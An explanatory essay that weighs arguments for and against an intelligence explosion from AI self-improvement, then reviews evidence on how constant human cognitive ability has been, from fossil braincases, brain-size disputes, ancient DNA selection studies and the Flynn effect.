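# Is an intelligence explosion plausible if human intelligence has barely changed for millennia?

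## The intelligence explosion and two opposite arguments from the constant human mind

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines start a chain of improvement that leaves human intelligence far behind. The idea dates from the 1960s. Believers and sceptics often start from the same observation, that human brains are much as they were ten thousand years ago. Sceptics infer that intelligence does not build on itself, since clever people have had millennia to make themselves cleverer and have not managed it. Believers reply that nobody in that time could directly alter the brain, so this has never been tested.

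### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the original argument in a few sentences. He had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and he believed that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early. In steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
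2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn.
5. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to make another invention.

Good attached a condition to the last point: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

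The claim that the machine could improve on itself is reasonable, because people would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a better designer ought to be able to improve on their work. Good did not spell out the step from one better machine to a series of them. The philosopher Toby Ord does so in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Ord also allows for series that only speed up progress by some multiple, and for series whose gains soon fizzle out.

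Good's premises don't fix how much better each new machine will be, so later writers have disagreed with his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" come. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5 per cent, and the next machine 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever as much as 22 per cent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the premise that would rule this out the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, quotes Chalmers and treats the size of these gains as the open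 problem. He calls them returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking.

AI companies now use AI systems for a large part of their own research, which has made Good's speculation a practical matter. On 28 September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urged governments to prepare for an explosion. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). They cite Anthropic's figure for the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. They also call the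 evidence for an explosion preliminary and in places mixed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and academics were more doubtful than people at the leading companies. The sample was small and not random (182 people were invited), and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the automation that Chan and colleagues describe.

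### Three things called intelligence

In this dispute, "intelligence" can mean individual ability, which is what one unaided mind can work out or learn, as distinct from what others have taught it. It can also mean collective capability, which is what a society can do with its people, knowledge, tools and institutions. People also use it loosely for the stock of knowledge, which is what earlier people discovered and passed on.

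A university student today can derive in an afternoon that planets move in ellipses, which took Johannes Kepler years to discover. She doesn't need to be more able than Kepler to do this, because she has calculus and Newton's laws, which he lacked. Landing a probe on Mars takes factories, budgets and several thousand specialists, and no single person could do it, however able or well-read. Knowledge and collective capability have grown enormously since the Stone Age. The observation that the human mind has stayed constant concerns only individual ability.

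Good's argument is weak here because he compared his machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), but no individual designs a modern computer chip or a modern AI system. A machine that beat every engineer one at a time might still be a worse designer than an industry. The usual answer is that anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of a program. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce), and that a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they allow a factor of ten either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate holds only if expert-level systems arrive and cost no more to run than current ones, but it shows how machines that outperform individuals could also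 outperform large groups, without the decades a society needs to raise and train people.

Psychologists use *g* to mean the common factor that explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In a draft chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against confusing *g* with the general intelligence that separates humans from other species. Differences in *g* are differences among people, and he wrote that on a scale from amoeba to human, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. Anyone who argues from the fact that Einstein did not build a better Einstein is therefore generalizing from a narrow range of possible minds.

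### Three kinds of growth

"Exponential" is the other word that causes trouble. Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and go through five rounds of growth:

| Kind of growth | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

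Linear growth adds the same amount every round. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every round, so its percentage rate stays constant, here at 100 per cent. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, here from 100 to 200 to 300 and upwards. All three rows begin with 1 and 2, so one round of improvement is not enough to tell which kind of growth is under way.

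Growth can also be faster than exponential if the steps stay the same size but each takes less time than the last. Chan and colleagues work through such a case, assuming that AI systems do all the research and that the quality of AI software at first doubles in 4.5 months. Their central estimates then imply that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the first four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, which Chan and colleagues list among the things that might prevent an explosion.

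Exponential growth need not be fast, however. Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Only the time per round differs between the two cases. For AI, the corresponding quantity is the generation time, which is the time from one system to the better system it helps to build.

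These distinctions affect what people think they are disagreeing about. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition in which AI builds better AI "faster and better than the last time" and the result is exponential growth. But rounds that deliver bigger gains in less time would give faster-than-exponential growth. Someone who expects AI to keep improving exponentially, as it has for some years, could therefore accept the exponential growth in that definition but reject the claim that each round is faster and better than the last.

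### The sceptic's argument

Both sides accept something close to a remark of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, that the human brain has not changed significantly for millennia. The sceptic's argument from it has five steps:

1. If intelligence fed on itself, minds as able as ours would have used their ability to raise their ability, and the gains would have compounded.
2. Clever people have had millennia in which to do this.
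3. Individual ability has not grown exponentially over those millennia.
4. So intelligence does not feed on itself.
5. A machine of human-level intelligence would be in the position those clever people were in, so its arrival would set off no explosion.

This argument is strong mainly because the period is so long that even very weak compounding should eventually become noticeable. An ability that grew by 0.01 per cent a year would be about 2.7 times as great after ten thousand years. Individual ability has no agreed unit, so that figure is loose, but a gap of roughly that size between us and the first farmers would be hard to miss.

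The argument's weak point is its assumption that people who had time to improve intelligence also had the means. An ancient Athenian who wanted a cleverer child could only choose a spouse carefully and hire a good tutor. He could not inspect the child's neurons, change some of them and see whether the result was an improvement. The sceptic can answer that ten thousand years of failure to find a method is itself evidence that the problem is hard, and that a machine no cleverer than we are would find it hard too. This reply seems fair, but it supports the weaker conclusion that intelligence is hard to improve, rather than that it cannot compound.

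The science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the AI researcher François Chollet have both written well-known essays against the intelligence explosion. A milder scepticism, which Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, does not rely on the human brain having stayed constant. It starts from the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while large numbers of clever people made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds. On this view, the gains from intelligence already compound at a modest rate, and replacing brains with silicon is no reason to expect a different kind of growth. AI would still speed growth up a good deal, but gradually and across the whole economy.

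### The believer's argument

The classic statement of the opposite case is the published version of the chapter that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2006, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. There Yudkowsky (2008) grants that people improve themselves to a limited extent, by learning and practice, and that discoveries help to produce further discoveries. But he thinks there is a level underneath that nobody has touched. All discovery starts in the brain, he argues, and the brains people have now are "much the same as they were ten thousand years ago". His argument comes out as follows:

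1. Improvement compounds strongly only when it improves whatever is doing the improving.
2. People have improved their skills, knowledge and tools, and some of these gains made later gains easier.
3. Nobody has rewritten the human brain, which does the discovering.
4. So the loop never closed in human history, and flat individual ability is just what one should expect to find there.
5. An AI system able to write AI programs could rewrite its own, and would then be better at rewriting.
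6. So for AI the loop can close, and its ability may increase extremely fast.

If the first four steps are right, human history contains no closed loop, so it cannot show whether closed loops succeed or fail. Someone who believes in an explosion still needs a positive reason to expect large returns, and Yudkowsky looked for one in evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each further step in ability was not vastly harder to reach than the last. He calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection is also a blind process working on whole populations, so the evidence bears on how far apart the steps are and hardly at all on whether a mind could find the next one by thinking.

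The claim that human intelligence has never been used to improve itself is also open to doubt. People think with the help of writing, arithmetic, diagrams and, lately, computers, and they have repeatedly used earlier versions of these tools to make better ones. If the thinker is a brain together with its tools, then people have been improving part of it since the invention of writing. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that the unchanged brain was the bottleneck. That is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

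### Where the two arguments part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions, most of them about matters of fact.

- Has individual ability really stayed constant? Average performance on IQ tests, which state a person's rank within a reference group, rose through the twentieth century. This rise, the Flynn effect, took place far too quickly for genetic change to explain it. If it was a rise in ability, the premise that both sides share needs amending.
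- What made knowledge and collective capability grow while brains stayed the same? If the answer is mostly larger populations and better ways of sharing ideas, then large numbers of AI copies might bring about a great acceleration even if no single copy were much cleverer than a person.
- Did people fail to raise their own ability because they could not get at the brain, or because improving a mind is too hard for minds like ours? Only the second answer counts against machines, since engineers can already inspect, alter and copy an AI system at will.
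- Do gains in AI make the next gain easier or harder to achieve? Chan and colleagues name four sources of friction: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs, which can last three months or more. The human record has little to offer on the last three. The technical obstacles that Field and colleagues heard about most were of this kind too, with computing power coming up in 11 interviews and data in 5.
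- What would a mind a thousand or a million times more capable than a human one be able to do? Some problems may give way to more thinking. Others wait on experiments, and a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years will take five years whoever designs it.

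## How constant human cognitive ability has been

Psychologists have given intelligence tests for little more than a century, so nobody knows how a Sumerian scribe or an Ice Age hunter would have scored. The belief that individual ability has stayed constant rests on indirect evidence from skulls, artefacts and DNA. A skull preserves the size and outline of a brain but not its wiring. A carved figure shows that its maker could carve, but a lack of carvings is only weak evidence that people couldn't make them. Ancient DNA shows which gene variants became more common, but inferring ability from those variants takes several further steps, some of them unreliable.

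### Fossil braincases

The inside of a fossil skull keeps an impression of the brain. Palaeoanthropologists study it by scanning the skull and building a digital cast of the cavity, called an endocast. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) studied endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils and found that brains had reached their present range of sizes by 300,000 years ago. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, held around 1,400 millilitres but were long and low, like those of earlier human species. The rounded brain shape of living people emerged gradually, at some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* highlights bulges in the parietal areas, which help with planning, number and tool use, and in the cerebellum, which contributes to movement and language.

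These dates are rough because the sample has no skulls from most of the period in which the shape is supposed to have changed. *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (*Archaeology* magazine, 2018) reports that four of the skulls are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old and that all the later ones are 36,000 years old or younger. Neubauer also writes, in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, that endocasts are "mute about internal brain organization", so a later change in wiring could have left no trace on the bone. Still, the outer form of the brain was modern at least 35,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed.

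### Whether brains have shrunk

Brain size over the last few thousand years is more controversial. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled 985 estimates of skull capacity from the last ten million years and used change-point analysis to find the dates at which the trend changed slope. They found that brains began to grow much faster about 2.1 million years ago, then grew more slowly after 1.5 million years ago. About 3,000 years ago brains began to shrink, 50 times as fast as they had grown. DeSilva's group suggested that people had come to store more knowledge outside their own heads and make more decisions in groups, so each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy. They compared humans to ants, which also live in large societies and divide up the work.

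Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the data and found no decline in brain size. Of the 987 specimens, 578 came from the last 100 years and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. The recent skulls included 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers, whose societies had not made the switch to farming that was supposed to have caused the decline. When Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens* and averaged the skulls within each century, they found no turning point near 3,000 years ago. They concluded that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years.

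DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that averaging by century can give a single skull from one century as much weight as several hundred from another. They dropped a disputed collection, added other skulls and compared Ice Age people directly with recent ones. The 136 Ice Age skulls averaged 1,458 millilitres, against roughly 1,300 to 1,350 for recent people, depending on the collection. They also listed 19 earlier studies, going back about 90 years, that had found a reduction in brain size, by 8.5 per cent on average.

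DeSilva's group seems to have the better argument on whether brains shrank, because it found a loss of 100 to 150 millilitres with each modern collection it tried. But two dozen skulls from several continents can hardly establish when the shrinkage happened, and the group accepts that its uneven sample may have made the estimated date too recent.

The loss is about one standard deviation, which is a lot for brain size, but its effect on ability is much less clear. Albert Einstein's brain was roughly 1,291 millilitres, slightly below the average even for DeSilva's modern sample. The 29 braincases from the later Ice Age in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* average 1,499 millilitres, so people then had larger brains, on average, than the people who later built steam engines. Brain size can also change without genetic change. Among the Americans born between 1930 and 1970 in *Trends in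 Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, those born later had larger skulls and brains, probably because of better conditions early in life. Worse conditions might have made early farmers' brains smaller.

### The long wait for art

As far as archaeologists know, people had modern-sized brains for about a quarter of a million years before anyone painted animals on a cave wall. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* dates cave paintings and representational figurines from about 40,000 years ago. There are earlier hints of symbolic behaviour, such as engraved ochre more than 70,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa, but even these came very long after brains reached modern size.

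One explanation for why there were few paintings 200,000 years ago and many 30,000 years ago is that the brain was still evolving. Hublin notes that the braincase gradually became rounder roughly in parallel with the gradual appearance of modern behaviour. The other explanation is that the brain was capable of modern behaviour early on, but bands were too small and scattered to build up much knowledge. Both explanations predict the same pattern of paintings, so the artefacts alone can't show which is right.

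People can have a mental ability long before they use it, so missing artefacts don't prove that the ability was missing. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until the nineteenth century most people in most countries could not read. Their great-grandchildren learned to in a few years at primary school, with no significant genetic change, so the capacity was already there. Similarly, an older site may lack figurines only because nobody there had thought of making one, or because they made them out of wood, which has since rotted.

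Artefacts give a minimum estimate of past cognitive ability. They show that at least some people 40,000 years ago could form a mental image of an animal and reproduce it in another material, which is demanding. Later tools are an even less useful gauge of individual ability, because technology advanced fastest while brains were, if anything, getting smaller.

### What constancy would require

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how fast a trait responds to selection, and it makes the claim of constancy look more surprising than it sounds. The breeder's equation is

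R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the parents, counting each parent once per surviving child, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from the additive effects of their genes. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

Ten thousand years is about 400 generations of 25 years. If heritability is 0.5 and the parents in each generation are on average 0.005 standard deviations (0.075 IQ points) more able than their generation as a whole, average ability would rise by 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 standard deviations a generation. Over 400 generations, that adds up to one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. A person of average ability at the start would be at about the 16th percentile at the end.

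The table gives the results for other strengths of selection, again with a heritability of 0.5. The middle column assumes that people have two surviving children on average and that the number rises linearly with ability.

| Selection per generation (standard deviations) | Extra surviving children per 1,000 people who are one standard deviation above average | Change in the average after 400 generations |
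|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.1 standard deviations (1.5 IQ points) |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2 standard deviations (3 points) |
| 0.005 | 10 | 1 standard deviation (15 points) |
| 0.02 | 40 | 4 standard deviations (60 points) |

An advantage of ten children per thousand people would be too small to detect in a village census, but if it had lasted since the first farms, it would have transformed the species. If ability stayed roughly constant, the net effect of selection on it must have been very close to zero, either because ability hardly affected how many surviving children people had or because opposing pressures cancelled out.

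The equation is only a rough guide over such a long time. It assumes heritability is fixed, but heritability depends on living conditions as well as genes, and nobody knows its value for the Bronze Age. With a heritability of 0.3, moving the average by one standard deviation would take selection of about 0.008 a generation instead of 0.005. The equation also leaves out new mutations, which are harmful on balance, so keeping the average constant would require slight selection in favour of ability to offset them.

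### Ancient DNA

Geneticists can now look for such weak selection directly, with the help of polygenic scores. To build one, they take a large sample of living people, often hundreds of thousands, and estimate at each of many variable places in the genome how much a trait differs, on average, with each extra copy of a variant. For any individual, they then multiply the number of copies by the estimated effect and add up the results:

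score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies a person carries at one place (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of each copy. Scores for ability often use years of schooling as a stand-in, because far more people have reported their schooling than have taken an ability test. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* gives a genetic correlation of more than 0.70 between schooling and ability.

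The largest study of this kind on ancient people is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. It analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, together with 6,438 living people. For each variant, Akbari and colleagues tested whether knowing when people lived helps predict how common the variant was, beyond what their ancestry predicts. They corrected for ancestry because migrants repeatedly replaced much of the population of Europe, and a newly arrived group may carry more of some variant for reasons unrelated to selection. An ordinary regression without this correction showed a highly significant trend in the score for height, which disappeared when they applied the correction.

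The upward trend in genetic scores for intelligence test performance did not disappear. Over ten thousand years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), and the average score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then is close to zero. The rise was also spread very thinly over the genome. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions, depending on the trait, before the signals for test results, schooling and household income lost significance. The rise in the schooling score held up when they used effects estimated in East Asians, whose ancestry differences are unrelated to those of ancient Europe. When they used effects estimated within families, which removes ancestry differences altogether, the evidence pointed the same way but was weaker.

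The rise of 0.74 is in standard deviations of the score, which captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait, so it doesn't show directly how much human ability changed. If the score accounts for a tenth of the variance in test results among living people, a round number chosen for illustration, the rise predicts an increase of about 0.23 standard deviations in test results, or 3.5 IQ points. If selection acted on ability itself, the variants missing from the score should have shifted too, and with a heritability of 0.5 the total increase would be a little over one standard deviation. The true figure could also be zero, since it isn't clear that selection favoured ability at all.

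Akbari and colleagues caution that there were no schools or intelligence tests for nearly all of the period, so selection must have acted on something else that involves some of the same variants. Metabolism is one candidate, because the variants that raise the scores for schooling and intelligence overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, and selection against body fat was stronger than selection for either score. The schooling score also mixes cognitive influences with others, such as persistence, and the team could not tell which of the two selection had favoured. Their results also bear on the dispute over shrinking brains, since they found no sign of selection on the variants that affect brain volume. That would be odd if evolution had cut brain size by a whole standard deviation in the same region and period.

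A polygenic score cannot show how able an ancient person was, because it leaves out the person's diet, illnesses and teaching, and its effects were estimated in societies where nearly every child goes to school. Comparing the average scores of different populations is even less reliable. Most variants in a score are only markers that sit near the variant that affects the trait, and the link between the two differs from one population to another. Some effects also have a social cause. If a country kept red-haired children out of school, variants for red hair would lower the schooling score there, and a geneticist who applied that score abroad would wrongly conclude that redheads everywhere had less aptitude. Differences in ancestry can also create false trends, as they did with height. Akbari and colleagues tested for change over time within one part of the world, after allowing for ancestry,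 and their results do not rank any groups, ancient or modern.

Selection can also change direction. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that selection had lowered the genetic predictor of years of schooling in Iceland over the past century, and Akbari and colleagues cite this as the opposite of their long-term trend. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* lists examples from Estonia, the Nordic countries and the United States in which the link between schooling and family size has run in opposite directions for men and women. But a century is only four generations, so even a fairly strong trend of this kind would have moved the average very little.

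### Crabtree's claim of decline

The Stanford biologist Gerald Crabtree (2012), in *Our Fragile Intellect*, argued that human ability has been falling for thousands of years. He offered to bet that an average Athenian of 1000 BC, if transported to the present, would be among the brightest people in the room. His argument is essentially a calculation:

1. Mutations in about 215 of the 818 protein-coding genes on the X chromosome cause intellectual disability. Counting only the well-studied cases brings the share down from a quarter to about a tenth.
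2. If other chromosomes are similar, full intellectual and emotional function depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes.
3. Each gene suffers about one harmful mutation per 100,000 generations, so one child in every 20 to 50 is born with a new mutation that affects the mind.
4. Over 3,000 years, or 120 generations, everyone has therefore very probably picked up two or more.
5. Life in dense, supportive societies has weakened the selection that used to weed such mutations out.

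The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the mutations that arise, not those that selection removes. Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus (2013), in *Our robust intellect*, replied that an irreversible build-up of harmful mutations is a problem for species that reproduce without sex. In a sexual species, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, so some children have fewer harmful mutations than either parent, and selection can favour them. They also argue that the X chromosome has unusually many genes active in the brain, which makes it a poor basis for an estimate of the whole genome. Many of the genes involved also do other jobs in the body, such as controlling cell division, so evolution would go on removing damaged copies even in a society that made no intellectual demands.

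When harmful mutations arise and disappear at steady rates, the number each person carries levels off. If each mutation reduces a carrier's expected number of children by 1 per cent, selection takes about 100 generations, on average, to remove it. With one new mutation in every 20 to 50 children, people would then carry between two and five each. Crabtree estimates that people now carry two or three, which is consistent with a stable number. His argument depends on selection having nearly stopped some 3,000 years ago, which is hard to believe because close to half of all children died before adulthood in most societies until the nineteenth century.

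Kalinka and colleagues concede that genes for the brain might carry an unusually heavy load of mutations. That would limit how complex a brain evolution can maintain, but it would not make ability decline century after century. The rise in polygenic scores that Akbari and colleagues found is also evidence against Crabtree's argument, but it doesn't refute him, because those scores consist mostly of common variants and he is concerned with rare, new ones. Selection did weaken in the last century or two, and ability may have declined slowly since then, but it cannot have fallen far in so few generations.

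### Why evolution might hold ability steady

Natural selection nearly quadrupled the size of the brain in six million years, so it may seem odd that it then left brain size unchanged or reduced it slightly. Brains were still growing fairly late in that period. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* finds that brains grew relative to bodies within each human species, and faster in the later ones.

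Energy is the most obvious limit on brain size. An adult brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses around 20 watts, a fifth of what the body uses at rest. At that rate, an extra 100 millilitres of brain would need about 30 kilocalories every day, even when food ran short. In primates, diet quality seems to predict brain size better than social group size does, according to *Shrunken Social Brains*. Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Human babies do much of their brain growth after birth, which eases the problem but leaves them helpless for years.

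Compared with these disadvantages, the gain from being cleverer may have been small. Selection favours ability only as far as it leads to more surviving children. A hunter who invents a better trap will feed his family well for a season, but his neighbours will soon copy it and eat just as well. The more people learn from one another, the smaller the advantage of being the one who thinks of an idea. This is close to DeSilva's explanation for shrinking brains.

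In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky analyzes brain size in terms of marginal returns. Evolution adds brain tissue only while the reproductive benefits of adding more outweigh the drawbacks. He takes the long growth of hominid brains as a sign that extra tissue kept providing a net reproductive benefit over a great stretch of evolution. By the same reasoning, growth ended when the drawbacks caught up with the benefits. A bigger or better-organized brain might still have thought better without increasing a forager's reproductive success. The brain's stability over the last 35,000 years is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on intelligence itself, though it doesn't show that the next improvements would have been easy.

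### How strong a version of "constant" survives

The best argument against a large change comes from Crabtree, even though he argues that ability has probably declined. He observes that groups whose ancestors separated tens of thousands of years ago have nearly identical intellectual capacities, whether they later lived in cities or as hunter-gatherers, and that people in the Americas and in Sumer invented writing independently. If ability had risen or fallen greatly since those migrations, the same large change would have had to happen separately on every inhabited continent. Small parallel changes are easier to imagine, because mutations occur everywhere and farming began in several places.

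There is little evidence that human cognitive ability has been strictly constant. Ancient DNA gives reason to suspect some genetic change, at least in West Eurasia, and brains have probably become smaller. The evidence suggests that the average genetic endowment for individual ability has changed by roughly one standard deviation at most in ten thousand years, and quite possibly by much less, though nobody can be sure in which direction. One standard deviation is the difference between an average pupil and one who does better than 84 per cent of the class. Teachers would notice a difference of that size, but it is tiny compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

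This weaker claim is enough to support the sceptic's third premise, that individual ability has not grown exponentially. Even if the rise in scores reflected greater ability, it levelled off about 2,000 years ago while populations and knowledge kept growing, whereas compounding growth would have accelerated. The claim is also enough for the believer's argument, because natural selection does not involve people redesigning their own brains.

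The claim that human intelligence has barely changed for millennia covers only innate ability. How well people can use that ability also depends on food, health and schooling, so the claim is compatible with the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century.

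## What the Flynn effect raised

Over the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about 30 points, or two standard deviations. Natural selection cannot work that fast. By the breeder's equation, with a heritability of 0.5, parents in every generation would have had to average a full standard deviation above their contemporaries, as if only the highest-scoring 38 per cent of people had had children. The cause must therefore lie in how people lived. It is much less clear whether individual ability rose or people only got better at certain kinds of question. If ability did rise, this is the main counterexample to the claim that human intelligence has stayed constant.

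### How new norms revealed the gains

The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large, representative sample, sets the sample's average at 100 and scales the results so that one standard deviation is 15 points. Every couple of decades the publisher revises the test and resets the average to 100 using a new sample. A whole population can therefore improve while its average IQ stays at 100. Psychologists noticed rising scores in the mid-twentieth century, but according to *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), they mostly attributed them to sampling error or statistical artefacts.

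Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, describe two ways to measure the hidden gains. One is to give the same people an old version of a test and a new one. If a class averages 100 on a test with this year's norms and 106 on the version from twenty years ago, today's children score 6 points higher than the children who set the older norms. The other is to give the same test to one generation after another, as some armies do with their conscripts.

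James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, used the first method on American data in 1984 and found a gain of 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year, as Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* recounts. At that rate, a defendant who would score 69 against current norms would get about 75 on a test with norms twenty years old. This difference matters in court because in some countries a person's IQ can affect whether a court may impose the death penalty.

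The fullest evidence comes from Pietschnig and Voracek, who pooled 271 independent samples from 31 countries, almost 4 million people in all, covering the years 1909 to 2013. They found gains for every type of ability, but of different sizes:

| Type of test | What it asks people to do | Average gain per decade (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next number in a series | 4.1 |
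| Spatial | Rotate objects mentally | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of the others | 2.8 |
| Crystallized | Show knowledge, such as the meanings of words | 2.1 |

The pace was uneven too. Full-scale scores rose by 0.8 points a decade at the start of the period, 7.2 in the 1920s and early 1930s, 2.1 from 1935 to 1947, 3.0 from 1947 to 1976 and about 2.3 since then. Gains on crystallized tests nearly stopped after 1987. If higher scores had made further increases easier, gains should have sped up, but they were fastest between the wars.

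### Falling scores

In several rich countries, scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. A review cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norway is the best-known case, because its army has tested nearly every young man for decades. The average score was 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975 and 99.4 for those born in 1989.

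Some researchers blamed genes for the decline in IQ scores, on the theory that less able people were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing brothers. Their data covered men born between 1962 and 1991, more than 730,000 of them according to the World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018). Full brothers get their genes from the same two parents, and the younger brother's genes are not systematically worse. If the decline came from a change in which families were having children, it would therefore show up between families but not between brothers.

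In Norway, the Flynn effect appeared between brothers as well as between families. In the cohorts up to 1975, scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them. In the later cohorts they fell by 0.33 and 0.34. The close match depends on corrections that Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*. A simpler comparison had found a much smaller decline among brothers than between families. The figures agreed once the researchers allowed for changes in how later-born sons fare and for regression to the mean, the tendency of a top scorer's brother to score closer to the average. They also found that more men had missing scores towards the end of the period, and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. Correcting for this gives a fall of about 5 points in 16 years, twice the fall in the raw averages.

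The results for brothers rule out genes as the main cause, along with anything else brothers fully share, such as their parents' education, but they don't show what the cause was. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) offers a less alarming explanation than most. The Norwegian army has used the same test since 1954, with sections on patterns of figures, similar words and mathematics. Nordmo and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from the word and mathematics sections. According to a summary with the same title by the test company RiotIQ, performance on the patterns has held steady for a generation, while mathematics scores are now lower than in 1957. The summary also notes that some of the vocabulary has become antiquated and that schools have moved away from calculation by hand. This fits the results for brothers, since a boy born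 in 1985 would have met fewer of the old words, and done fewer sums on paper, than a brother born in 1978.

The evidence is less clear for the United States. According to Reason, Flynn and Shayer (2017) found that American scores were still rising by 0.3 points a year between 1989 and 2014. But Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, found lower scores in later years among people of the same age, using data from 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. Averaged over ages 18 to 60, scores on the 35 questions used throughout the period fell by 0.013 standard deviations a year, or about 2 IQ points a decade. The fall was steepest among people in their late teens and early twenties.

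The trend varied by skill. Scores for completing patterns fell by a little over a point a decade and scores for letter and number series by a little under two, while verbal reasoning stayed flat. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, which the survey included only from 2011, rose by 4.5 points a decade. The participants were volunteers who found the survey through search engines and social media, and the sort of person who does that may have changed over the 13 years. Dworak warned against concluding that Americans were becoming less intelligent, and suggested in Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023) that people might instead have got worse at taking this kind of test.

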